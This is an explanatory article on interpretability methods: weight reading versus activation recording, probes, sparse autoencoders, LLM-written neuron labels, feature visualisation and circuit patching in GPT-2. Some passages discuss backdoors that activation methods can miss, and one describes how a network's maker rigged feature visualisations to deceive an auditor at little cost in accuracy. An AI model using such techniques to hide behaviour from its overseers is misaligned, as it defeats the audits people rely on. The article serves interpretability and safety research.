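# Running a neural network versus reading its weights: simulation-based and introspective approaches to interpretability

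## Two ways to study a trained network

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Networks need explaining because their rules come from training rather than from an engineer. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does well on examples, and its makers cannot simply read the resulting program. To learn what the program does, researchers can run it on inputs and watch how it responds, or they can study the numbers without running it.

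### The parts of a network

A network's weights are the numbers that training sets. Together with the architecture, which specifies how the units connect and what arithmetic each one performs, the weights determine the output for every possible input. A forward pass is a single run of the network on one input. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer, until the last layer produces the output. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with each input while the weights stay the same. Chris Olah's informal 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to a compiled program file and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs.

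An input distribution is the set of inputs that a claim about a network covers, along with how often each input occurs. For example, "this classifier is right 98% of the time" means little unless we know which pictures it was tested on.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. Standard examples are a curved edge and a car. Olah concedes that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to find, since this one leaves out any property for which people have no concept. He prefers to think of features as the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed. Features can be hard to separate when a network stores more of them than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

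### Running the network and reading it

In the simulation-based approach, a researcher runs the network on chosen or generated inputs and draws conclusions from its outputs or internal activations. In the introspective approach, a researcher or a program analyses the weights and architecture without running any inputs through the network. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave a language model the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, with no way to run them, and described the task as "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation".

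Recording activations is a simulation-based method because the conclusions depend on which inputs the researcher runs. The division between black-box and white-box methods would instead group it with weight analysis, since both require access to the network's internals. Suppose a researcher runs a network on 10,000 newspaper sentences and finds a unit that responds only to the names of countries. The unit might also respond to chemical formulas, and the researcher would miss this if none of the sentences contained one.

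Researchers who otherwise work quite differently object that methods that run a network are limited by the inputs they use. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, note that every method that characterises neurons from a dataset is limited by the variety of examples in it. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, call activation methods "reactive" because they need a forward pass on specific inputs. These methods can therefore miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) unless someone already knows which inputs to try.

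The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the mathematics of AI safety, takes a stricter view. If two neurons' activations correlate on a hundred samples, its researchers do not assume that they correlate in general. As statistics, this is too strict, because a random sample does support a conclusion about the average over the distribution it came from. ARC's reason is that training has pushed the weights toward whatever looks good to the people doing the training, so good behaviour on the inputs they can see is weak evidence about behaviour on other inputs.

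The common methods fall on either side of the line as follows.

| Method | What the researcher does | Needs internals? | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Runs inputs and records outputs | No | Simulation-based |
| Probes | Trains a small classifier to predict a property of the input from recorded activations | Yes | Simulation-based |
| Sparse dictionaries | Learns from recorded activations a set of directions, few of which are active on any one input | Yes | Simulation-based |
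| Patching | Swaps activations from one run into another and measures the effect | Yes | Simulation-based |
| Weight analysis | Inspects, multiplies or decomposes the weight matrices | Yes | Introspective |

The distinction between running a network and reading its weights applies better to the steps of an investigation than to whole projects. Räuker and colleagues sort methods by the part of the network they explain, and under "weights" they list weight-masking, in which a researcher blanks out as many weights as possible while preserving performance on some subset of the data. The result is a claim about weights, but the evidence comes from running the network many times. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) is a milder case. It breaks down the weight matrices of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without running any images, but it names the directions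 it finds by running a long list of concept words through CLIP's text half.

### A rare trigger

A very small example shows what reading can do that running often cannot. Take a unit with ten inputs, each of them a bit (0 or 1), that computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ − 9.5)

where ReLU returns a positive number unchanged and turns anything else into zero. With nine ones the sum is 9, the expression in brackets is −0.5 and the output is zero. With ten ones the output is 0.5. So the unit fires on exactly one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs.

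Suppose a unit has ten binary inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 9.5. A researcher who tries a hundred random inputs has a chance of 1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰, or about 9%, of seeing it fire. Otherwise, the researcher sees a hundred zeros and would naturally conclude that the unit is dead. Anyone who reads the weights and threshold can tell immediately that the unit fires only when all ten inputs are 1.

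In general, a behaviour that occurs at rate p stays unseen in N independent random runs with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ

which for small p is close to e^(−pN). To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, a researcher needs roughly 3/p runs. For the ten-bit unit that is about 3,070, three times the number of inputs that exist, because random draws repeat themselves. Nobody would sample in that situation; it is easier to try all 1,024. But give the same unit a hundred bits and a threshold of 99.5, and trying everything would take some forty trillion years at a billion runs a second. The weights are no harder to read than before.

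Olah argues for reverse engineering networks because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input size, while the weights are a finite description of what the network does with all of them. Olah adds that considering only realistic inputs helps less than one would hope, because even these vary in a huge number of ways. For example, an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side.

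The example overstates the advantage of reading weights, though, partly because the formula assumes random inputs and researchers can choose theirs. Someone who thinks of trying all ones finds the trigger in a single run. Someone who can record the sum before the ReLU can find it without luck in eleven runs, by starting from all zeros, switching on each bit by itself, and noticing that every one raises the sum by exactly 1. That last inference also relies on the architecture, which guarantees that the contributions add. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies outputs too rare to turn up in random samples from small language models, and one family of methods it tests searches deliberately for inputs that produce them.

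The ten inputs in the example also come with labels. Deep inside a network, x₁ would be the activation of an earlier unit, possibly one that responds to several unrelated things. We learn little from a weight of 1 on x₁ if we don't know what x₁ represents. Olah makes the general point that a weight describes how earlier activations affect later ones, so its meaning depends on theirs. This is the main reason introspective work on large networks so often takes its features from recorded activations.

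The weights also don't show how often the trigger occurs. The figure of 1 in 1,024 assumed ten independent fair bits. If all ten are instead copies of one coin flip, the same unit fires half the time. A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the safety group Apollo Research, argues that this problem also affects safety work, because identical weights might be safe on one distribution of problems and unsafe on another, and nobody can tell which from the weights alone. The post itself raises the opposite concern, that methods which decompose activations in isolation may find structure in the data that the network doesn't use.

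### A network that is easier to run

Many questions about networks concern averages, and there sampling does very well. Monte Carlo sampling means running randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. If the quantity of interest has standard deviation σ over the input distribution, the typical error of the average after N runs is

σ/√N

so that halving the error takes four times as many runs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* states the rule the other way round: an error of ε standard deviations costs about 1/ε² runs. Its example is a circuit with a yes-or-no output that a rough argument expects to say yes half the time, when the true rate is 0.49. Telling the two apart takes about 10,000 runs, since at that point the typical error has fallen to 0.005 and the gap of 0.01 is twice as large.

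The formula does not include the size of the network or the number of possible inputs. A larger network takes more compute per run, but its size does not by itself increase the number of runs needed.

Simulation can work even on a network built to be unreadable. ARC and the competition site AIcrowd run a contest on untrained networks with random weights. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published entries, gives their size as 32 layers of 256 units, or about 2.1 million weights. These weights contain no trigger and nothing a person could recognise. Yet 10,000 runs are enough to estimate the average activation of any unit to within about 1% of its standard deviation. This takes about 21 billion multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can finish in seconds.

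A program can calculate with such weights even though they are useless to a human reader. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a program that estimates a wide random network's average output more accurately than sampling does, without running the network.

Sampling is much less efficient for estimating the rate of a rare behaviour. For a behaviour of rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). For the ten-bit unit, σ is about 0.03, which is about 30 times the rate itself, about 0.001. Estimating that rate to within a tenth of its value therefore takes roughly 100,000 random runs.

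### Competing names

Papers more often use other names for the two approaches. Gentile and colleagues define "activation-based" interpretability as the study of a model's responses to inputs and "weight-based" interpretability as direct inspection of the weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) also uses the term "weight-based". These terms are close in meaning to "simulation-based" and "introspective", except that "activation-based" is an awkward label for a plain behavioural test, which records no activations.

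ARC makes a slightly different distinction, between "sampling" and "mechanistic" estimators. A mechanistic estimator may run the network on some inputs, provided it never assumes that the remaining inputs behave in the same way. Suppose a rough calculation puts a network's average output at 0, and a hundred of its 2ⁿ possible inputs then all return 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, while ARC's estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it changes its estimate only for the hundred inputs it ran. The term "mechanistic interpretability" is much broader. It covers any attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations, and most of that work involves running the network constantly.

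"Introspection" is the more confusing term, because in recent work it usually refers to a model explaining itself. Li's *Introspective Interpretability* requires that a model's descriptions of itself match its behaviour or mechanisms, that changing one changes the other, and that the model does better at this than an outside model with the same resources. The last condition rules out a model that runs a copy of itself and reports what it observes. Li calls methods that study a network from outside "extrospective", which would include a researcher reading weights. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a stricter test, which also requires the report to come from an internal representation of the state it describes.

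Researchers disagree about whether models can do this. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned several models to describe the features of one of them, Llama-3.1-8B. On a 100-point scale of agreement with reference descriptions, Llama scored 76 and Qwen3-8B, a different model of similar size, scored 70. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are not persuaded by the broader case for introspection. In their experiments, four open models often misidentified a suggestive prompt as direct tampering with their activations, which looks more like detecting an oddity than self-inspection. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed. A positive answer would be about self-reports and would not show how much an outsider can learn from the weights.

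"Simulation" has a second meaning in the automatic labelling of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a description of every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2, then scored the descriptions with a "simulator". Li and colleagues also use one. Given a description such as "city names", the simulator predicts how strongly the feature would respond to each word of a text if the description were right. The best description is the one whose predictions correlate most closely with the real activations, which come from running the network.

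Kabra and colleagues use "simulation" in one more sense. They trained a language model to work out a tiny network's output from its weights and a given input. In effect, the language model performs the network's forward pass, one input at a time. In their later experiments, it answers questions about the weights without being given an input, which is the introspective approach.

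## Recording what parts of a network respond to

Researchers often study the inside of a network by running many inputs through it, recording the activations, and looking for what the inputs that produce a given response have in common. They can do this for a single neuron or for any direction in a layer's activation space, because projecting the activations onto a direction gives one number per input, as a neuron does. Below, "unit" means either one. A recording can show that a unit's activation correlates with some property of the input, but not that the activation affects what the network does next.

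### The inputs that activate a unit most

The simplest method is to collect maximally activating examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and saved each sentence's activation vector x, the 768 numbers produced by the final layer. To study a neuron, they sorted the sentences by that neuron's number and read the top ten. To study another direction v, they sorted by the dot product ⟨x, v⟩ instead. If the top ten sentences share a topic or grammatical form, researchers guess that the neuron or direction detects it.

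Feature visualisation builds an input instead of searching for one. A unit's activation a(x) is a differentiable function of the input x, so a researcher can calculate how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower it. Starting from random noise, the researcher repeatedly moves the image uphill,

x ← x + η ∇ₓa(x)

where ∇ₓa(x) is the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels and η is a small step size. The weights stay fixed throughout. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) did this for the "bell pepper" output of an image classifier and got an unrecognisable pattern. Practitioners therefore add terms that favour natural-looking images, which they call image priors. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Olah and colleagues, goes through the common tricks. The finished picture thus depends partly on the unit and partly on someone's idea of what a picture should look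 like.

Unlike a dataset, gradient ascent can reach inputs nobody supplied, but it isn't guaranteed to. For the unit that fires only when all ten of its inputs are 1, the ReLU is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient at a random starting point is almost always zero and the search can't start. The researcher would have to maximize the sum before the ReLU instead.

### Probes and sparse dictionaries

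With a probe, the researcher starts from a property and looks for it in the activations. The first step is to gather inputs with and without the property (sentences that do and don't mention a year, say) and record a layer's activations x on each. The researcher then fits a vector w and a number b so that

w · x + b > 0

when the property is present. Accuracy on fresh inputs measures how well a simple linear rule can recover the property from that layer.

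Probes can do almost as well on randomly chosen neurons as on neurons labeled with the concept being tested. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) trained probes on neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. They measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false alarms and misses. The probes averaged 0.73 with 16 neurons whose labels matched a concept, and 0.69 with 16 neurons drawn at random from a layer. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is somewhere in the activations, but it is weak evidence of which neurons are responsible for carrying it. It also doesn't show that later layers use the information.

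Sparse dictionaries are a response to superposition. Single neurons mix several features, so researchers need a better set of directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network with one very wide hidden layer. It turns an activation vector x into a long list of coefficients z, and then rebuilds x from them:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f is a function such as ReLU that sets many coefficients to zero, and each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. Training minimises the average over recorded activations of

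‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the coefficients' sizes, weighted by λ. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce x perfectly using an arbitrary mix of directions, since it has many more directions than x has dimensions. Some variants instead cap the number of non-zero coefficients.

When two things usually occur together, the sparsity term in the loss tends to favour one direction for the pair. In two dimensions, for example, rebuilding the activation (1, 1) from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) takes two coefficients of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. If the dictionary also contains the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, one coefficient is enough, and the penalty falls to about 1.41.

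Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so it is hard to check whether the resulting directions match them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used artificial data with known features. The study drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each artificial activation from about 20 of them, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on the result, each with 3,200 slots. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

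This test is hard because it packs 32 features into each dimension. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used an artificial dataset with only two per dimension (512 features in 256 dimensions) and recovered almost all the directions, given a well-chosen λ. But the bias toward frequent features follows from the loss, which averages over inputs. A feature that appears once in ten million words contributes almost nothing to it, however important the feature is when it appears.

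### Cost and scale

One forward pass per input is enough to record every unit in the layer. The full BERT recordings contain about 480 million numbers, which take up 1.9 gigabytes at four bytes each. A researcher who only wants the top ten sentences per neuron can discard the rest during the run.

Dictionaries need far more data. Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The layer produces 2,304 numbers per token, so storing them all at two bytes each would take about 2.3 terabytes. The training program can hold a rolling buffer instead, and Heap and colleagues used one of 10 million tokens. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train one dictionary on a single A100 graphics card. At that rate, training one for each of the model's 26 layers would take 13 days on one card.

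These requirements are modest, which helps explain why observational methods reached large commercial models early. Korznikov and colleagues list Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 among the models for which researchers have trained dictionaries. Each pass through a larger network takes more computation, but the procedure stays the same, and researchers can record layer 11 without first understanding layer 10. The recorded vectors are also much smaller than the network. Gemma-2-2B has over two billion weights, but the layer in question has only 2,304 activations per token.

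Reading the top examples is harder to scale, because the dictionary for that one layer has 73,728 directions and no one is going to read the examples for all of them.

### Labels written by a language model

In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons from a few text excerpts marked with each neuron's activations. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. They also tried explanations derived from the weights, but their main procedure relied on recorded activations.

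Bills and colleagues ran this loop on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which they took to mean that the explanation covered most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Scores rose when GPT-4 had to propose counterexamples and revise its explanation, and when the explainer was more capable, though GPT-4 still did worse than people. They warned that even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation and might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

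Huang and colleagues then tested 300 labels drawn at random from the 1,700 or so that scored 0.8 or more, about 0.6% of the total. They had another language model list words and phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences, to see whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired, to see whether those words fitted the label. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the words that fitted its label, and only 50% of the words it fired on fitted the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these 300, labels with higher scores from GPT-4 did not do better on these tests (the correlation was −0.1).

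The gap comes from sampling. The original score used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five drawn at random. A neuron that fires only on "2000" might carry the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is half wrong, but the error shows up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, five draws will catch the error about 0.5% of the time. A test that deliberately includes "2001" because the label mentions it will catch the error at once.

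Huang and colleagues also swapped neuron values between runs, a form of patching, and found no evidence that the neurons carried the labelled concepts toward the output.

Later pipelines keep the same loop but use less compute for the prediction step. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, a model reads the label and sorts 100 excerpts into those that activate the unit and those that don't. Half of them do, so guessing would score 0.5. Directions from a fully trained dictionary averaged about 0.90. That is much higher than the 2023 score, but the two scores measure different things, and a high score on this kind of test is easy to get.

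### One neuron, several meanings

The BERT recordings came from four collections of text, and Bolukbasi and colleagues read the top examples for each collection separately. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the pattern differed between collections. The top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer site, asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which suggested that the neuron detected questions about songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events. Those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set was consistent enough to support a confident label on its own.

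To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random draws. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences, so the patterns were mostly real. But the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, and directions chosen at random in the activation space had patterns in 82% of their sets. There is no reason to expect a random direction to have a function in the network, so a clear pattern in a unit's top examples isn't good evidence that the unit has a function.

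Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and alike. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the Quora sentences furthest along a direction are in a different place from the furthest sentences in the novels. Annotators who saw patterns too readily added to the illusion. One found 1.6 patterns per direction, while another found only 0.56.

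Some directions kept their meaning across collections. The team divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. Within a single collection, this happened for 23–30% of word–neuron pairs, against 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, which is far more than chance would produce across four, but most of the apparent meanings were still tied to one kind of text.

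The experiment was small (25 neurons and 33 random directions) and used one vector per sentence from one model. The obvious remedy is to record on more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes its examples from the Pile, a mixture of many datasets, and considers only neurons that promote one particular next word. It suggests that this may avoid the illusion, but grants that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. More varied text also cannot show how a neuron responds to a trigger phrase that the text doesn't contain.

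### The rest of a unit's range

Top examples and feature visualisation both describe a unit by the inputs that activate it most, but a unit's activation is usually far below its maximum. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this leaves out. They set each neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image in a standard test set. They then added up the changes, starting from the images that activated the neuron most.

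| Images included, from the highest activation down | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top half | 77% |

Each of the top 15 images matters about nine times as much as other images, but there are so few of them that a labelling method that looks only at these 15 covers about a quarter of one percent of what the neuron does. A neuron may also respond to a different subject at lower activations. Neuron 136 responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower activations to dogs and similar animals.

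*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) presents an automatic labelling method for image networks. Its labels fit the top 0.1% of images by activation quite well, but images sampled from the top 1% and 5% often show something only loosely related to the label. Labels for colours fit these wider samples better than labels for objects did. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that masking lower bands of activation, one at a time, changed an image network's predictions about as much as masking the highest band, although masking the lowest band had the least effect.

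Feature visualisation also has a mathematical limit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked how well someone could predict a unit's response to a new input after seeing only its maximum and minimum. Guessing halfway between the two is never wrong by more than half the range. They proved that for neural networks in general no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another function with the same extremes that behaves differently in between. For example, the ten-input unit outputs 0.5 when all ten inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A unit that outputs 0.05 times the number of ones has the same maximum in the same place, and also outputs 0 when every input is 0. But when nine inputs are 1, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.45.

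A worst-case proof needn't describe ordinary networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested one, the image classifier Inception-V1. They generated an image for each output class and compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those caused by real photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a generated cat were about as different from those for real cats as the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third, so generated images evidently produce the same output through different processing. The researchers still think such images are useful for exploring, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

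They also showed that a network's maker could exploit this to mislead an auditor who relied on visualisations. They added a classifier that tells photographs from generated images, and used it to make an output unit respond to feathers in photographs but produce a different picture of their choosing when visualised. When they rigged every output unit this way, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

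### Dictionaries from untrained networks

If a dictionary describes what a network has learned, it should differ greatly from a dictionary for a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, trained dictionaries on the activations, and had a language model label 100 directions from each dictionary. They also tested the models as they were before training. As a control, they kept the trained weights but fed in fresh random noise for every token, so no token had a consistent representation.

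The control scored near chance, but the random networks did not. For the largest model, their label scores overlapped with those of the trained network, and many of the standard reconstruction measures were also similar. The gap was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores differ between trained and random networks with a single layer. Heap and colleagues also trained the dictionaries on ten times as much text for two of the smaller models and got similar results.

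The random networks preserved the structure of the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse mixture of directions, x = Dz, where z indicates which words or features are present. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is the same sparse mixture with new directions, so a dictionary can still find one direction per word after a random layer. The examples from the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model are consistent with this. One direction fired on "trainers" and another on "papers", and labels for such directions are easy to write and confirm.

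The dictionaries differed in a way that the usual scores didn't reflect. In the trained network, directions in later layers fired on a wider variety of words, and some of those directions still had accurate labels, such as one for economic development terms. In the random networks, each direction fired on little more than a single word, at every depth. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score doesn't show that a dictionary has found something in a trained network, though they don't claim that dictionaries find nothing there.

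In a complementary test, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but fixed parts of the dictionary at random values. In the mildest version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Those dictionaries nearly matched normal ones on label accuracy (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well a single direction could pick out a concept (0.69 against 0.72).

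"Random" is a little loose as a description, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with something at right angles to that starting point, so it can still learn a good deal. The versions with completely frozen directions are a cleaner test. They matched normal dictionaries at picking out concepts, with both scoring 0.70 in one setting, but were much worse at reconstruction, explaining 58% of the variance where a normal dictionary explained 85%. It seems that with tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

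### Features of the data or of the network

Researchers at Apollo Research argued in 2025 that the problem is more basic than the scores. Methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation find whatever structure the activations have, including structure that comes from the data and that the network may not use. Their simplest example is a network that receives two related inputs and treats them as independent.

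Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, passes each through its own hidden unit unchanged, and outputs 2x + y. Nothing in its weights connects the two, but in the data y always equals x², with x between 0 and 1, so the recorded activations (x, x²) trace a curve. A dictionary that uses the network's own axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), represents the point (0.5, 0.25) with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.25, which sum to 0.75. A dictionary that replaces (0, 1) with the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 needs coefficients of 0.25 and about 0.35, which sum to 0.60. Both rebuild the point exactly, and the same comparison holds all along the curve. The training loss penalises this sum, so it favours the diagonal. A researcher would find that the diagonal fires most when both numbers are large, and might well conclude, wrongly, that the network has a feature for this. The network would compute 2x + y in the same way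 if y were unrelated to x.

The post gives another example that starts from features the network does use. One layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with four directions can represent each object with one active direction (such as "red square") or with two ("red" and "square"). The sparsity term favours using one direction. Whether that matches the network depends on how later layers use the activations, and the activations don't contain that information.

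Several commenters objected that this was less serious than it sounded. One argued that if we can tell that a network represents red squares and red circles, we already know a lot about it, and we can add the effects of the two to get the effect of red. On this view, the job is to translate a network's workings into human terms, and there is no single correct way to divide them up. One author replied that by that standard the plain neurons are also fine, since they represent the activations without error, and that the point was supposed to be to find divisions that make the later computation simple. The author agreed that the post contained no conclusive argument.

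Another suggestion was to train dictionaries with information from more than one layer, for example by having them predict a layer's output from its input. The authors also favour this direction but doubt that current versions solve the problem. A commenter gave a good reason for doubt. If a layer merely rotates the curve in the example, the curve is present both before and after the layer, so a dictionary trained on both sides will still find it.

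The most practical reply was to intervene. If changing a feature during a run changes the output as expected, the network must be using that feature or something close to it. Later results from Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the match can be quite loose. In one of their tests, a program picks dictionary coefficients to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speak French. Normal dictionaries scored 0.72 on such edits, and the loosely anchored random ones scored 0.73. Dictionaries with completely fixed random directions did worse, at 0.57 to 0.62, but still did moderately well. An edit can evidently succeed with many different sets of directions, including some that had little chance of becoming the network's own.

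## Changing a network's activations while it runs

Recordings show which activations correlate with a property of the input, but not whether the rest of the network uses them. To find out, a researcher can change an activation partway through a run, let the network finish, and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner connect this method to an account of causation from the philosophy of science, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

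### One pair of prompts

The best-known worked example is indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

At the end of a run, the network produces a score, or logit, for every possible next word. Wang and colleagues measured the difference

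logit(Mary) − logit(John)

which is positive when "Mary" is the more probable of the two. A difference of d makes "Mary" e^d times as probable as "John", so a difference of 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1. Over 100,000 such sentences the average difference was 3.56, and the right name came out ahead 99.3% of the time. The measure ignores every other word, though, and the right name had an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy at 79.7% on its own set of prompts.

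Patching one component takes three runs:

1. Run the original sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run a second sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sam gave a drink to", and save the component's activation.
3. Run the original sentence again, but put the saved activation in place of the component's own, and let the later layers recompute.

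If the difference between "Mary" and "John" falls from 3.5 to 1, the component was supplying information about the names, and the output depended on it. If the difference stays at 3.5, either the component wasn't supplying that information or something else made up for the loss.

The choice of second sentence determines what the swap tests. Both sentences above have the same grammar, so the swap preserves any information the component carries about grammar and changes only what it carries about the names. If the second sentence only reversed the order of "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause, the swap would test for information about their positions.

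Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of swapping it. The simplest version sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's average output as a constant. They therefore replaced each activation with its average over many sentences built on the same template, each with three unrelated names. Averaging removes information about which names are in the sentence but preserves what the sentences share, such as the fact that a certain word is a name.

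### Assembling a circuit

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each layer. At each position in the text, an attention head assigns weights to the words so far and copies information from those with the largest weights. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output through the heads. They used path patching, in which the swapped activation reaches only one chosen destination and the other heads still receive the original. This separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

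The researchers began by patching each head's direct path to the output. Only a few heads in the last layers mattered. Patching three of them sharply lowered the logit difference. These three attended mostly to "Mary" and raised the score of whichever name they attended to, so the researchers called them name movers. Patching two other heads raised the logit difference, so these heads normally push the network away from the right answer. The researchers speculate that these two heads keep the network from being too confident when it is wrong.

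The evidence for this circuit comes mainly from interventions, but the team also used the weights to check that the name movers copy names in general. They multiplied the network's early representation of a name by the head's fixed output matrix and looked at which words this promoted. The name itself was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

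The team then found four earlier heads that determine where the name movers attend. Patching them made the name movers attend more to "John". Tracing back another step, the team found heads that detect the repetition of "John". The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class of heads | What they do in the sentence about Mary and John |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", locate the first one and signal the repetition |
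| Previous token | Mark the word after the first "John" as coming after "John" |
| Induction | At the second "John", find that mark and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | Bring the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Take over if the name movers stop working |

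When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, they were surprised to find backup heads that began to do the same job, so the logit difference fell by only 5%. Someone who ran only that experiment might conclude that the name movers hardly matter. The researchers guess that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

### How good the circuit is

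To test a circuit's faithfulness, researchers ablate all the heads outside it and measure how well the remaining heads do the task. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference of 3.56, a shortfall of 0.46. But a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was off by only 0.1. A circuit can therefore score well on faithfulness even if it leaves out heads that the network uses.

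Wang and colleagues added a harder test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full network to perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. The two performed alike when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. There were too many sets to try them all, so the researchers also searched for sets that would make the circuit fail the test, and found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has a simple explanation for them.

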